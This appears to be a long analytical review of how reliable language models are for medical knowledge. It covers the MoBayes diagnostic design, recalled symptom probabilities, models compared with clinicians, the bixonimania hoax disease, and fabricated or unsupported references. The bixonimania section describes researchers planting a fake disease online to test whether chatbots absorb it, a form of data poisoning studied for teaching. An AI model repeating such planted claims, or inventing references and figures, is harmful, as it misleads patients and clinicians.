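MoBayes splits a consultation between two programs. A small, cheap language model turns the patient's words into a finding, such as "fever: yes", and phrases the next question. A conventional program makes the diagnosis, using a table of how common each disease is and how often people with that disease have each symptom.

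The program starts with a probability for every disease and updates all of them after each answer:

new probability ∝ old probability × [*c* × P(answer | disease) + (1 − *c*)]

Here *c* is a weight for how sure the patient sounded, and the program rescales the results to add up to 100%. In an invented example, pneumonia and bronchitis start out equally likely, and the table has fever in 80% of pneumonia patients and 20% of bronchitis patients. A clear "yes" to fever has a weight of 1 and moves the probabilities to 80% for pneumonia and 20% for bronchitis. "Maybe" has a weight of 0.5 and moves them to 60% and 40%.

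At each step, the program picks the question that should most reduce uncertainty about the diagnosis. After at least 12 questions, it gives a diagnosis if one disease's probability has passed a set threshold. If none has after 20 questions, it abstains.

Kesmen and colleagues begin their case for this design with the diagnostic programs of the 1970s and 1980s. One program for abdominal pain used very simple probability calculations and outperformed senior clinicians. Few doctors adopted such programs, largely because somebody had to enter every finding in a fixed format. Language models removed that requirement, but nobody can inspect the probabilities inside them. MoBayes stores the probabilities in a table, so a hospital can read the figure behind a diagnosis and correct it, or replace the whole table with one for its own population, without retraining anything.

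This argument is good whether or not the numbers in the table are right. But it means somebody has to check them, and Kesmen and colleagues compared their recalled figures only with another model's, not with published ones.

### How the model filled in the table

For the recalled version, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 each produced a table for the same 18 diseases. Each model first listed features for each disease, including symptoms, medical history and habits, and reused entries from a growing shared list where it could. It then gave the probability of each feature in each disease or, for features that vary in severity, a probability for each level from 0 to 5. The prompt included instructions to give medically plausible values and avoid extreme certainty.

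Software rejected entries that broke the rules of probability, such as a set of severity levels whose probabilities did not add up to 1. This check misses false numbers that follow those rules. The program then turned each probability into a count out of 100 and added one to every count, so that no single answer could rule out a disease. A recalled 90% became 91 out of 102, or 89%, and a recalled zero became 1%.

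GPT-5.4's table has 160 features and about 2,900 combinations of feature and disease. Like the triples in GPTKB, the figures have no source, population or year, even though the share of pneumonia patients with a fever depends on their age and whether they are in hospital or at home.

According to the first version of the paper, which calls the system BMBE, every disease in the recalled tables started with the same probability, 1 in 18 (5.6%), rather than a frequency supplied by the model. A language model estimated how common each disease is among emergency patients, but Kesmen and colleagues used those estimates only to sort the results into common and rare diseases. The experiment therefore tests recalled symptom probabilities and provides almost no evidence about recalled prevalence.

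Equal starting probabilities would be a serious fault in a real clinic. If one disease is 20 times as common as another and the symptoms fit both equally well, the more common one is 20 times as likely, but MoBayes would rate them equally likely.

### Results with recalled and data-based tables

A separate version of MoBayes used DDXPlus, a public dataset of synthetic patients covering 49 diseases. Kesmen and colleagues built the table by counting symptoms in about a million of the dataset's records, and took the disease frequencies from the same records. They compared each version with large models that conducted the whole consultation alone. The figures below are the share of 50 simulated patients for whom the correct disease ranked first.

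| | Table recalled by GPT-5.4 | Table recalled by Gemini 3.1 | Table from DDXPlus |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoBayes with a small GPT model | 70% | | 78% |
| GPT-5.4 alone | 72% | | 60% |
| MoBayes with a small Gemini model | | 64% | 74% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro alone | | 70% | 60% |

MoBayes beat the large models by 14 to 18 percentage points with the DDXPlus table but came out slightly behind them with recalled tables. Kesmen and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the advantage comes from the design rather than from better information. The results fit the opposite explanation at least as well, because the lead disappeared when MoBayes lost access to the data behind its test patients. The two tests also used different diseases, so they can't show which explanation is right.

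The design helped the small GPT model, which got 52% right alone and 70% with the program. The small Gemini model improved only from 62% to 64%, a difference of one patient.

Differences of a few patients mean little here, because apparently the same set-up scored 78%, 76% and 70% on DDXPlus in three of the paper's experiments.

Kesmen and colleagues also stress that the large models did worse on rare diseases than on common ones, while MoBayes with GPT-5.4's table did equally well on both. But they generated the same number of candidate patients for every disease, then chose 50 of those patients, with at least one for each disease. A program that treats all diseases as equally common therefore starts with the right assumption for this test, while a doctor who leans towards common diseases, as she should in practice, scores worse.

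The same problem affects their test of whether disease frequencies matter. On DDXPlus, MoBayes got 70% right with both the dataset's real frequencies and equal ones. Kesmen and colleagues attribute this to the 12 or more answers that follow, which can outweigh the starting frequencies. That is plausible, as the example of repeated tests shows. But the most common disease in the dataset is around 200 times as frequent as the rarest, and the test included about one patient per disease, so accurate frequencies had little chance to help.

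### Patients generated from the same model's figures

The test of the recalled tables used simulated patients, not real ones. The model that supplied the table also supplied the probabilities that a program used to decide at random whether each patient had each symptom.

Suppose GPT-5.4 wrongly recalled that 60% of people with pneumonia have a rash. About 60% of the simulated pneumonia patients would then have a rash, and a program that treated a rash as a sign of pneumonia would diagnose them correctly, so the false figure would score as well as a true one. The first version of the paper draws the patients from the table itself, while the revised version describes a separate round of questions to the same model. A separate round would penalize figures that change between answers, but not an error the model makes every time.

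The simulation also suits MoBayes because it generated each symptom independently, and MoBayes multiplies probabilities as if symptoms were independent. In real patients, fever and chills tend to occur together, so counting them as separate evidence makes the program too confident.

Kesmen and colleagues meant the test to compare designs, and for that purpose it is reasonable to give every system the same invented patients. It can't show that the table matches real ones. The nearest thing to an outside check is an experiment in which each table faced the other model's patients:

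| | Patients from the same model | Patients from the other model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 table: correct disease first | 70% | 52% |
| Gemini 3.1 table: correct disease first | 64% | 42% |
| GPT-5.4 table: correct when at least 70% confident | 100% | 68% |
| Gemini 3.1 table: correct when at least 70% confident | 90% | 75% |

Part of the fall in the first two rows occurred because the models named their features differently, and only about half of each model's features could be matched to the other's table. The fall among confident diagnoses is more worrying, since missing information should make a program less confident rather than confidently wrong. However, each of those percentages is based on only 12 to 22 patients, and the simulated patients sometimes made up answers about symptoms they had no information on.

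The figures were close for the 810 pairs of feature and disease that appeared in both tables, with a correlation of 0.93 and an average difference of 7 percentage points. Kesmen and colleagues take this as a sign that leading models have broadly consistent medical knowledge. This consistency is weaker evidence of accuracy than it may seem, because the two models were probably trained on many of the same textbooks and could share the same mistakes. Most of the probabilities were also low, and agreement that most symptoms are rare in most diseases is enough to produce a high correlation.

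### What the AgentClinic test adds

AgentClinic-MedQA is a benchmark that other researchers built from medical exam questions, so its patients do not come from the recalled table. Kesmen and colleagues again had a language model write the symptom probabilities and gave all diseases the same starting probability.

An earlier prompt asked for probabilities on a simple verbal scale, but the figures bunched at a few values, so the program could not tell similar diseases apart. The new prompt gave the model a range for each kind of symptom, such as 40% to 60% for a common one and 65% to 85% for a typical one, and told it to vary the figures within each range. A 73% in this table is therefore the model's judgement that the symptom is typical, plus some variation that the prompt required, and not a measured frequency.

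On the first 50 cases, MoBayes with the small GPT model ranked the correct disease first 76% of the time, compared with 60% for GPT-5.4 alone. The confidence intervals overlap (64% to 88% and 46% to 74%). Adding another 50 cases lowered MoBayes' overall figure to 70%. The same small model scored 71% when simply instructed to reason step by step, and 80% in one version of MEDDxAgent, a system of cooperating AI agents.

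On 100 DDXPlus patients, MoBayes beat the step-by-step prompt by 82% to 52%, using a table that came from the same dataset as the patients. Its large lead disappeared where a model had written the table.

Still, a tool built on useless figures would score far below 70%. The recalled probabilities are evidently close enough to textbook medicine to solve exam cases, where patients tend to have textbook symptoms. The models may also have seen some of the questions in training, and the list of features came partly from the benchmark's own patient descriptions.

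### Recalled figures against independent records

The newer *ProbMedTOD* (Saley, Gurnani and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the missing test. Saley and colleagues had Gemini 3.8 Flash build a similar network of diseases and symptoms in November 2026. The model took the links between them from reference pages, such as those of Britain's National Health Service, but supplied the numbers itself, including how common each disease is. The researchers then tested the network on DDXPlus patients and on notes from real hospital stays.

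The network ranked diseases well. Given a patient's findings, it put the correct disease in its top five for 73% of the DDXPlus patients and 70% of the hospital patients with lung conditions. Random ordering would have done so for 10% and 28%, respectively.

The individual probabilities were much less impressive. Saley and colleagues compared the recalled symptom probabilities with those in a million DDXPlus records, using a measure of distance that is zero for a perfect match. The recalled figures scored 0.38, compared with 0.41 for numbers drawn at random from a fitted bell curve and 0.50 for completely random ones. The 0.03 improvement over the bell-curve draws is very weak evidence that the estimates are good, although Saley and colleagues present the results as support for them. DDXPlus is itself synthetic, generated from a company's private medical database, so some of the distance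 may come from flaws in the dataset.

A program can rank diseases well with inaccurate probabilities because the ranking depends mainly on which symptoms are linked to which disease. Saley and colleagues corrected the list of symptoms and the links, then replaced the recalled probabilities with those from the data. Correcting the links raised the share of correct first diagnoses by 10 to 12 percentage points, while replacing the probabilities added only 3 to 6.

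The probabilities that the network attached to its diagnoses were affected more. The Brier score is the average squared gap between a stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower is better. Always saying "50%" scores 0.25. The network's confidence in its top diagnosis scored worse than that, with 0.39 on DDXPlus and 0.44 on the hospital notes. Small errors compound in this kind of calculation. If ten answers each overstate the evidence for a disease by a factor of 1.5, the odds end up 58 times too high. A single correction that made all the probabilities less extreme lowered the scores to 0.22 and 0.18, but finding the right correction required patients with known diagnoses.

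Even this check did not cover the recalled disease frequencies. Gemini had estimated them for the general population, while everyone in DDXPlus is ill, so the two sets of figures were not comparable.

The network did not make strong models more accurate. Gemini 3.8 Flash ranked the correct disease first for 70% of DDXPlus patients without the network and 67% with it. Qwen3 8B, a small open model, improved from 37% to 48% with the network. If this holds generally, the main reason to give a leading model an explicit table is that people can inspect and correct it, which is the reason Kesmen and colleagues start from.

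### How models compare with clinicians

Neither system's tests included doctors. The best comparison with doctors comes from two earlier studies. In *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*, Morgan, Pineles and colleagues (2021) gave 553 American clinicians short cases and asked how likely a disease was before a test (the *pre-test probability*) and after a positive or negative result. In *Artificial Intelligence vs Clinician Performance in Estimating Probabilities of Diagnoses*, Rodman, Buckley and colleagues (2023) put the same five cases to GPT-4, 100 times each. The table gives the median answers.

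| | Before the test: reference | GPT-4 | Clinicians | After a positive test: reference | GPT-4 | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 25–42% | 72% | 80% | 46–65% | 95% | 95% |
| Breast cancer | 0.2–0.3% | 1% | 5% | 3–9% | 8% | 50% |
| Reduced blood flow to the heart | 1–4% | 3% | 10% | 2–11% | 69% | 70% |
| Urinary tract infection | 0–1% | 26% | 20% | 0–8% | 90% | 80% |
| Hypothetical disease | not asked | | | 2% | 2% | 95% |

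GPT-4's estimates were usually more accurate than the clinicians', but the clinicians did poorly. GPT-4's typical pre-test estimate fell within the reference range in only one of four cases, and the clinicians' typical estimate did so in none.

Rodman and colleagues report that GPT-4's estimates before testing had a smaller average error than the clinicians' in every case, including the urinary one, where its median was further from the truth. The clinicians' answers in that case varied widely, and a few very high answers raised their average error. Repeated answers from a single model vary less than answers from 553 people. The patient had bacteria in the urine but no symptoms of infection. Some clinicians noticed this, but GPT-4's estimates apparently reflected the question's suggestion of an infection.

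The last case required only arithmetic, and GPT-4 solved it. The typical clinician answered 95% when the correct answer was 2%, ignoring prevalence, as in the opening example.

The heart case shows that a model can start from the correct prevalence and still misjudge a test result. GPT-4 correctly began at 3% but jumped to 69% after a positive stress test, which implies that the result multiplied the odds of disease by about 70. The reference values imply a multiplier of only 2 or 3. A program that converted GPT-4's starting estimate to odds and multiplied them by a published figure for the test would have got this right, which is a fair argument for Kesmen and colleagues' separation of language from calculation. Rodman made a similar point to Medical Xpress (2023), comparing the model's estimates with people's spot judgements rather than an epidemiologist's calculations.

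A year later, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024), in *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, repeated the cases with OpenAI's o1-preview. Its probability estimates were about as good as GPT-4's, except after the stress test, where they were closer to the reference range. It was better at diagnosis, though. On 70 difficult published cases, it gave the exact diagnosis or one very close to it 89% of the time, compared with 73% for GPT-4.

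Models also misjudge how much a risk factor matters. *Using Large Language Models to Suggest Informative Prior Distributions in Bayesian Statistics* (2025) compared three chatbots' estimates of how strongly various factors predict coronary artery disease with a well-known dataset from Cleveland. The paper reports that all three estimated a far stronger effect of age than the data showed and gave ranges that were too narrow. Some of the disagreement could come from the dataset, because doctors had already referred its patients for heart imaging, and age may predict disease less well among such patients than in the general population.

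The worst results came from a test on data from real hospital patients, though the models were weaker. In *Position Paper On Diagnostic Uncertainty Estimation from Large Language Models*, Gao, Myers and colleagues (2024) gave Mistral-7B and Llama3-70B the vital signs and laboratory results of 660 patients and asked how likely each was to have sepsis, an abnormal heart rhythm or heart failure. On average, the models' stated probabilities separated patients with a condition from those without it no better than chance.

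They were also far from the true rates. For heart failure, which 11% of the patients had, Llama's probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by an average of 77 percentage points, so its average estimate must have been at least 66%. When Gao and colleagues added the patient's sex to the description, the gap fell to 1 point. Knowing someone's sex can't improve an estimate of heart failure that much, so the estimates must have depended heavily on the prompt's wording.

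## False figures with sources attached: bixonimania and tests of chatbot references

The figures in a recalled diagnostic table have no sources, so a careful user has some reason to doubt them. Readers trust a figure more when it has a footnote, but the footnote may cite a paper that does not exist or a real paper about something else. It may also cite a paper that does contain the figure, but the figure was made up, as happened in 2024 with an eye disease called bixonimania.

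### An eye disease invented in Gothenburg

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, wanted to show her students how text on the internet ends up in a chatbot's answers. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, she explains that language models learn largely from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. She decided to plant a made-up disease and see where it turned up. According to NDTV's *Researchers Invented A Fake Eye Condition*, she chose the name bixonimania so that any doctor would recognize it as fake, because mania is a psychiatric term that wouldn't be used for an eye condition.

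Bixonimania supposedly turns the eyelids pink after too much blue light. Osmanovic Thunström's team first wrote about it in March 2024 in a post on the blogging site Medium, then uploaded two preprints, papers posted online without peer review. *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* (2024), by the fictitious Izgubljenovic, Tippet and colleagues, describes a program that recognizes the disease in photographs. The preprint server received the manuscript on 15 April, approved it on 25 April and put it online the next day.

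The text states several times that it is a hoax. The results section says that "this entire paper is made up", and the conclusion mentions the disease's "fictional nature". The paper lists funding from the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation "for its work in advanced trickery", and one reference is labelled as fictional. The lead author's name means "lying loser", according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*. The other preprint, *Bixonimania* (2024), followed on 6 May. It reports a trial on "fifty made-up individuals", some with skin types Q to Z on a scale that runs from I to VI.

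Chatbots were describing the disease as real before the end of April 2024. Smithsonian magazine, drawing on an April 2026 report in Nature, quotes Microsoft's Copilot calling it "an intriguing and relatively rare condition" and Google's Gemini attributing it to "excessive exposure to blue light". ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms matched the disease. NDTV reports that Perplexity, a search engine that uses a language model to write its answers, gave its prevalence as one in 90,000 people.

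Some of these answers came from questions that named bixonimania and so implied it existed. Others came from questions about eyelid colour and blue light. Osmanovic Thunström told Scientific American that when she described only symptoms, chatbots first suggested conjunctivitis, allergies and other conditions, and suggested bixonimania only after she had ruled those out and the conversation had turned to screens. These examples show that chatbots could repeat the hoax, but not how often they did.

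The disease appeared in a journal article that November. Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra (2024), in *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact*, studied 250 patients in India with dark circles around their eyes. In a passage about screen time, they call bixonimania "an emerging form" of the condition and cite the preprint about the trial. Cureus, the peer-reviewed journal that published the article, retracted it on 30 March 2026, after 16 months. Nature published its report on 7 April. Three days later, the preprint server withdrew Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep's *Bixonimania*, which had been online for nearly two years, for "fabricated and non-authentic content".

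NDTV reports that chatbots changed their answers after Osmanovic Thunström wrote about the experiment, and that Google attributed Gemini's mistake to an earlier model. But a chatbot that now identifies bixonimania as a hoax may have retrieved the news coverage or been trained on it, so its answer is not evidence that it would identify another hoax.

### Where "one in 90,000" came from

Perplexity took the figure from an existing source. The abstract of the first preprint says that the disease affects "roughly 1 in 90,000 individuals", and a match that exact is very unlikely to be chance. In *BIXONIMANIA & CO*, a guest post for the Medical University of Vienna's library, Heilig cites Nature and dates Perplexity's answer to 27 April 2024, one day after the preprint went online. Nobody could have trained and released a model on the preprint in a day, so Perplexity must have retrieved the number.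 The preprint is the most likely source, though the figure could also have come from the team's earlier blog post, "How many people suffer from Bixonimania?"

The figure appears only in the abstract. The rest of the preprint doesn't state who was counted, where or when, and its "millions of images" show people it describes as fictional. The jokes are all outside the abstract, which reads like a summary of ordinary research. A search system that took its answer from the abstract alone would have retrieved the prevalence figure but none of the admissions that the paper was fake. The abstract's only clue is that it defines blue light as 500 to 700 nanometres, which is mostly green to red, and a reader would need to know some physics to notice.

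A reader who knew some epidemiology could also have noticed that the preprint's numbers make little sense together. It reports a specificity of 0.90 for its detector. If one person in 90,000 had the disease, the detector would wrongly flag about 9,000 healthy people for every patient, so it could hardly be the promising tool the preprint describes.

In a narrow sense, retrieval worked correctly, because Perplexity accurately reported what was in its source. Search replaces the risk that a model recalls a figure wrongly with the risk that it picks a bad source. This usually helps with a well-studied disease, since most pages about it repeat measured figures. Bixonimania had no measured figures to contradict the hoax. Real but obscure diseases pose nearly the same problem, because a search may find only one paper that gives a prevalence.

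The case is much weaker evidence about recall, although Osmanovic Thunström set out to demonstrate how models are trained. Smithsonian magazine gives only the month for the answers from Copilot, Gemini and ChatGPT, and at least the first two could search the web. A proper test would have been to ask a model trained after April 2024, with search switched off, how common bixonimania is. An answer of one in 90,000 would be good evidence that it had memorized the preprint, since a guess would more likely be a rounder number such as one in 100,000. The test would also need a control, a disease name that had never appeared anywhere, to show how often the model treats an invented name as a real disease. It is probably too late to run this test with bixonimania, because newer models may have learned the same figure from articles about the hoax.

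### From a chatbot into the literature and back

A language model can invent a figure, a writer can publish it, and a later model can retrieve it or learn it in training and present it as evidence. Researchers have documented several of these steps, but bixonimania is not an example of the full sequence, because people rather than a model invented the disease and its prevalence.

The best evidence that model inventions get into journals concerns references. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) cites an estimate that 89% of biomedical papers published at the end of 2025 showed signs of AI-assisted writing. An earlier audit by the same researchers covered open-access papers in PubMed Central, a large archive of medical articles, and flagged thousands of references as suspected fabrications. These references had plausible titles and authors,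 but their identifiers belonged to unrelated papers. In one article on urinary surgery, 18 of the 30 references were fabricated. Such an audit can't show which model produced a reference, and people can invent references too, but the number of cases and their typical form make chatbots the most likely source.

It is less clear how bixonimania got into Cureus. NDTV takes the citation as a sign that researchers rely on AI-generated references. That is possible, but the researchers could also have found the preprint through an ordinary web search for blue light and eyelids, and the citation gives its title and address correctly. The citation does suggest that nobody, including the reviewers, read the preprint closely. The prevalence of one in 90,000 is not in the article because Banchhor and colleagues cited the preprint that doesn't contain it.

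Osmanovic Thunström believes that the Cureus article made chatbots more confident because they could now find the disease in a peer-reviewed journal. This is plausible, but she doesn't describe comparing their answers before and after the article was published, and the answers that Smithsonian magazine quotes date from seven months before it appeared.

| Step | Documented | Possible, but not shown by these cases |
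|---|---|---|
| A model invents something | Wrong disease figures and non-existent references | |
| A writer publishes it | Thousands of suspected fabricated references in medical papers | An invented prevalence published in the same way |
| A chatbot retrieves it | Perplexity's use of a figure that people had invented | Retrieval of a figure that a model had invented |
| A later model learns it | | Recall of the invented figure with search switched off |

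The table has gaps partly because numbers are hard to trace. A fabricated reference is easy to detect because the paper can't be found, but an invented prevalence looks like any other. The Cureus article contains a better example of this than bixonimania. Banchhor and colleagues write in their introduction that the prevalence of moderate to severe dark circles among Indian women is as high as 50%, and give no reference. Only 42% of the patients who came to their own clinic with dark circles had a moderate or severe case, so it would be odd if half of all Indian women did. They may have meant half of the women who have dark circles, which is a different measure. Someone copying figures into a knowledge base might question a disease called bixonimania, but would have little reason to question the 50% figure.

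A false figure can seem to have independent support once it has been copied. Suppose a model invents a prevalence of 3 per 100,000 for an obscure disease and adds it to an online encyclopedia. One review article copies the figure from the encyclopedia, and another copies it from the first review. A chatbot that searches the web now finds three pages that agree, although nobody has counted any patients. If a model is trained on those pages, the figure appears three times in its training data. The model will probably repeat it more consistently, so asking the same question several times is less likely to expose the error. The only way to check the figure is to follow the citations back and see whether they lead to a study that counted cases.

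Corrections spread less reliably than the claims they correct. Cureus can attach a retraction notice to its own copy of an article, but not to copies that developers have already collected for training.

### Three questions about a reference

Suppose an article says that 2% of adults have a certain skin disease and cites a paper. A checker needs to ask three things:

- **Does the paper exist?** Its identifier should lead to a paper with the same title and authors. A program can check this for thousands of references.
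- **Is it about the subject?** A real paper on how to treat the disease may say nothing about how common it is.
- **Does it state the figure?** The paper might report that 2% of patients at a skin clinic have the disease, or that 2% of adults develop it each year. Neither supports the claim, even though a search for "2%" would find both.

Each question is harder to answer than the one before, and most tests of chatbots cover only the first one or two. In the Sanofi study, all the references that ChatGPT-4 gave were real, but Zhu and colleagues found only 51.9% of them relevant. ChatGPT-4 had answered 76% of the questions correctly. If each answer had one reference, at least 24% of the answers combined a correct figure with an irrelevant reference. One would expect this if the model recalled the figure first and found a reference afterwards.

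Bixonimania passes all three checks because the preprint existed, was about bixonimania, and gave a figure of one in 90,000. Someone checking a disease figure therefore also has to ask how the source arrived at it. The preprint doesn't explain this, and a real paper that took its figure from somewhere else may not either.

### References that models recall

Tests of whether chatbots' references exist go back to 2023. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) summarizes the early ones, starting with a study by Walters and Wilder. They had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write short literature reviews on 42 topics and checked all 636 references by hand. GPT-3.5 had fabricated 55% of its references and GPT-4 18%. The fabricated references often combined real authors' names with invented titles, so a reader who recognized a name might well have taken the reference for a real one.

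Later studies found that models fabricate more on less familiar subjects. One, by Mugaanyi and colleagues, checked 3,451 references from four models against a database of publications and found error rates above 80% when the prompts mentioned lower-income countries. This matters for disease figures because these countries often have the fewest published surveys. A model asked for the prevalence of a disease there is less likely to have been trained on a real figure or to be able to cite a real paper.

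A newer test suggests that the problem persists. On 10 March 2026, Seifi and Seyfi (2026), in *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, asked GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-4 for references on ten topics in neurocritical care, the intensive care of patients with brain injuries, strokes and similar conditions. They gave each model the same prompt for each topic, with web search switched off, requesting exactly ten peer-reviewed references from 2020 or later and instructing it not to fabricate any. Two specialists who did not know which model had produced which reference then looked up all 300 and agreed on the score for 95% of them.

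Each model gave 100 references, so these figures are both counts and percentages. The first three rows are calculated from the published rates.

| | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-5.3 | Grok-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 77 | 31 | 27 |
| Minor error, such as a wrong page number | 13 | 25 | 7 |
| Major error, such as a wrong title or journal | 2 | 17 | 16 |
| Fabricated | 8 | 27 | 50 |

Some inaccuracy appeared in 55.0% of the references, including the 28.3% that were fabricated. The 55.0% figure slightly overstates the problem, because 45 of the 165 faulty references had only a minor error and a reader could probably still find the paper. Of all the references, 40% were fabricated or seriously wrong.

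The prompt probably caused some of the fabrication. A model that remembers six suitable papers can't give exactly ten without inventing four, whatever else the prompt tells it. An encyclopedia template that requires a reference after every figure can cause fabrication for the same reason. But all three models got the same prompt, and DeepSeek-V3 handled it far better than the others, although its first version dates from 2024. Builders therefore can't assume that the newest model will give the most reliable references.

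Results also varied widely by topic. Grok-4 made no errors on dangerously high pressure in the skull, but all its references were wrong on two other topics. Each model's 100 references came from only ten answers, so its overall rate depends heavily on which topics the researchers chose. After allowing for this, Seifi and Seyfi found that chance could explain the gap in fabrication between Grok-4 and GPT-5.3, but not DeepSeek-V3's lead over both.

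A missing identifier is a modest warning sign. Of the fabricated references, 54% lacked one, compared with 26% of the others. By the counts these percentages imply, about 45% of the references without an identifier were fabricated, compared with 20% of those with one. But an identifier doesn't prove that a reference is real, because all eight of DeepSeek-V3's fabricated references had one. Seifi and Seyfi also report three fabricated references whose identifiers worked correctly. This should be impossible by their own definitions, because a correct identifier leads to a real paper with the cited title and authors. Perhaps the identifiers led to similar papers, which would fool anyone who clicked the link without comparing the details.

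This study didn't check whether the accurate references supported a particular claim, so at most 31% of GPT-5.3's references could have been both correctly cited and useful. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* used prompts closer to how people write, asking for references to go with passages of biomedical text. It also judges whether the references exist and have the right details, and it distinguishes models that invent papers from those that decline to give a reference or misstate the details of a real one.

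### References from models that search

A model that searches before it answers can copy the address of a page it has just found, which should prevent most fabricated references. It can still cite a page that doesn't support its answer. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) used a system called SourceCheckup to test for this in *An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references*. The models they tested are now old, but the method applies to any model that gives links.

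SourceCheckup tests language models on medical questions, most of them generated by a language model from reference pages and the rest taken from a public forum. The model under test answers each question and provides its sources. As in the LLMpedia audit, a model judge (here OpenAI's GPT-4o) then splits the answer into statements and checks each one, but only against the pages the answer cites. Doctors who judged a sample of the same statement-source pairs agreed with GPT-4o about 88% of the time.

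The researchers ran seven models on 800 questions, which produced some 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of the answers contained at least one statement that the cited sources did not support. GPT-4o with web search was among the best, but about 30% of its statements lacked support, and nearly half of its answers were not fully supported.

Those two results for GPT-4o measure the same failures, one by statement and the other by answer. If each answer had five statements, and each statement had an independent 70% chance of being supported, only 17% of answers would be fully supported. The actual share was a little over half, so the unsupported statements must have been concentrated in certain answers. The rate per statement is more useful for someone checking a disease figure, but it covers every kind of medical statement, and figures may be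 supported more or less often than the rest.

A statement can be true even if the cited page doesn't support it. A model with search often mixes what it found with what it already knew and puts one link at the end of the paragraph. If the page describes only a disease's symptoms and the model adds a prevalence from memory, the link wrongly appears to support that figure. Better search can't fully prevent this, but the builder of a knowledge base can, by making the model quote the sentence that contains the number and having a program confirm that the sentence is on the page. This check would have accepted bixonimania's prevalence of one in 90,000, but rejected every prevalence the model added from memory.

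### How often human authors misquote

Researchers also cite papers for claims the papers do not support. Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, combined 46 studies that had checked about 32,000 quotations in medical articles. A quotation here is any statement with a reference, even if it is in the writer's own words. They found that 16.9% of quotations were wrong (confidence interval 14.1% to 20.0%) and 8.0% contained a major error. The error rate had not improved over time.

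| Who gave the references | What was measured | Share that failed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 2023 | Does the paper exist? | 18% |
| ChatGPT-4 in the Sanofi study | Is it relevant? | 48.1% |
| Three models without search, 2026 | Does the paper exist? | 28.3% |
| GPT-4o with search | Do the sources support the statement? | about 30% |
| Human authors of medical papers | Does the source support the statement? | 16.9% |

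Only the last two rows measure roughly the same thing, but the comparison favours the human authors. They chose which statements to support with a reference, and reviewers and editors saw the papers before anyone checked the quotations. SourceCheckup judged every statement in a chatbot's first draft, including general remarks that a human author would not have referenced. People checked the quotations, while a language model checked most of the chatbots' statements. The gap between 30% and 16.9% might narrow or disappear under the same conditions.

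The tests of recalled references allow a rougher comparison with human authors. A paper that does not exist can't support a claim, so a model's references fail at least as often as it fabricates them. The fabrication rates for Grok-4 (50%) and GPT-5.3 (27%) are already above the 16.9% failure rate for human authors. DeepSeek-V3's 8% is lower, but that doesn't show it is better than a human author, because nobody counted how many of its real references would also have failed.

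These two groups are also becoming harder to tell apart. *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication* cites a survey in which nearly 70% of mental health scientists said they used ChatGPT for research tasks such as writing and coding. Most of the papers behind the human error rate predate such tools, so the rate is a baseline for people working without them. A fair test would remove the references from a set of sourced statements in recent papers and have both researchers and models supply new ones for specialists to check.

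## Checking single figures against the literature: high blood pressure and ALS

Someone who doubts a figure in a knowledge base can ignore any reference attached to it and look for a published figure. Finding one is often quick, but it is harder to tell whether the two figures measure the same thing. A checker who skips that step may replace a correct figure with one that measures something else. This section uses two invented examples of lines a model might write, one about hypertension (high blood pressure), which nearly half of American adults have, and one about ALS, which about one American in 11,000 has.

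### Restating the claim and finding a reference value

The first line, "hypertension affects about 32% of US adults", includes a country and an age group but no date, case definition or type of prevalence. The checker has to supply these as an ordinary reader would. "Affects" suggests people who have the condition now, so the full claim is that about 32% of people in the US aged 18 and over had hypertension, as American guidelines now define it, in the most recent period with data.

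The searcher should get this claim without the number, because a search that includes 32% favours pages containing that figure, including some official ones. They should look for the latest national estimate, with its definition, dates and method, and write down the answer before anyone compares it with the recalled figure. The checker should also set the tolerance beforehand, because it is tempting to widen it after seeing how far apart the numbers are.

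The search leads to *Hypertension Prevalence, Awareness, Treatment, and Control Among Adults Age 18 and Older* (National Center for Health Statistics, 2024), which gives a prevalence of 47.7% for August 2021 to August 2023. The estimate comes from NHANES, the survey that includes physical examinations. The figure includes people whose blood pressure was at least 130 mm Hg when the heart beats or at least 80 between beats (written 130/80), and people who take medication to lower it. A later report from the same centre, *Prevalence of Cardiovascular Disease Risk Factors in Adults* (Couch, Mascarenhas and colleagues, 2025), still used that round of the survey.

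A recently updated page may contain older data. *High Blood Pressure Facts*, from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), cites death records accessed in February 2026, but its prevalence figure, 48.1%, comes from a survey that ended in March 2020. In this case the survey's age makes almost no difference.

The recalled 32% is about a third lower than 47.7%, a difference far too large to accept for such a common condition. The checker should still find out what else 32% could refer to before calling it an error.

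### Why 32% and 47.7% can both be right

Until 2017, American guidelines set the threshold for hypertension at 140/90. That year the American College of Cardiology and the American Heart Association lowered it to 130/80. Researchers can isolate the effect of this change by applying both definitions to the same people. Among 9,623 adults in NHANES between 2011 and 2014, the prevalence was 31.9% under the older guideline and 45.6% under the newer one. In a country with 250 million adults, the new threshold would classify about 34 million more people as having hypertension.

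So 32% is almost exactly right for the older definition, and it seems to have stayed right. Of the 119.9 million adults who met the newer definition between 2017 and March 2020, about half, or 60 million, took medication. According to the CDC page, another 19 million had readings of 140/90 or higher and were not taking medication they may have needed. These two groups make up 32% of adults. The 19 million may be a little low, because the page also gives it as nearly two-thirds of 34 million, which would be closer to 23 million, but that would raise the result only to 33%.

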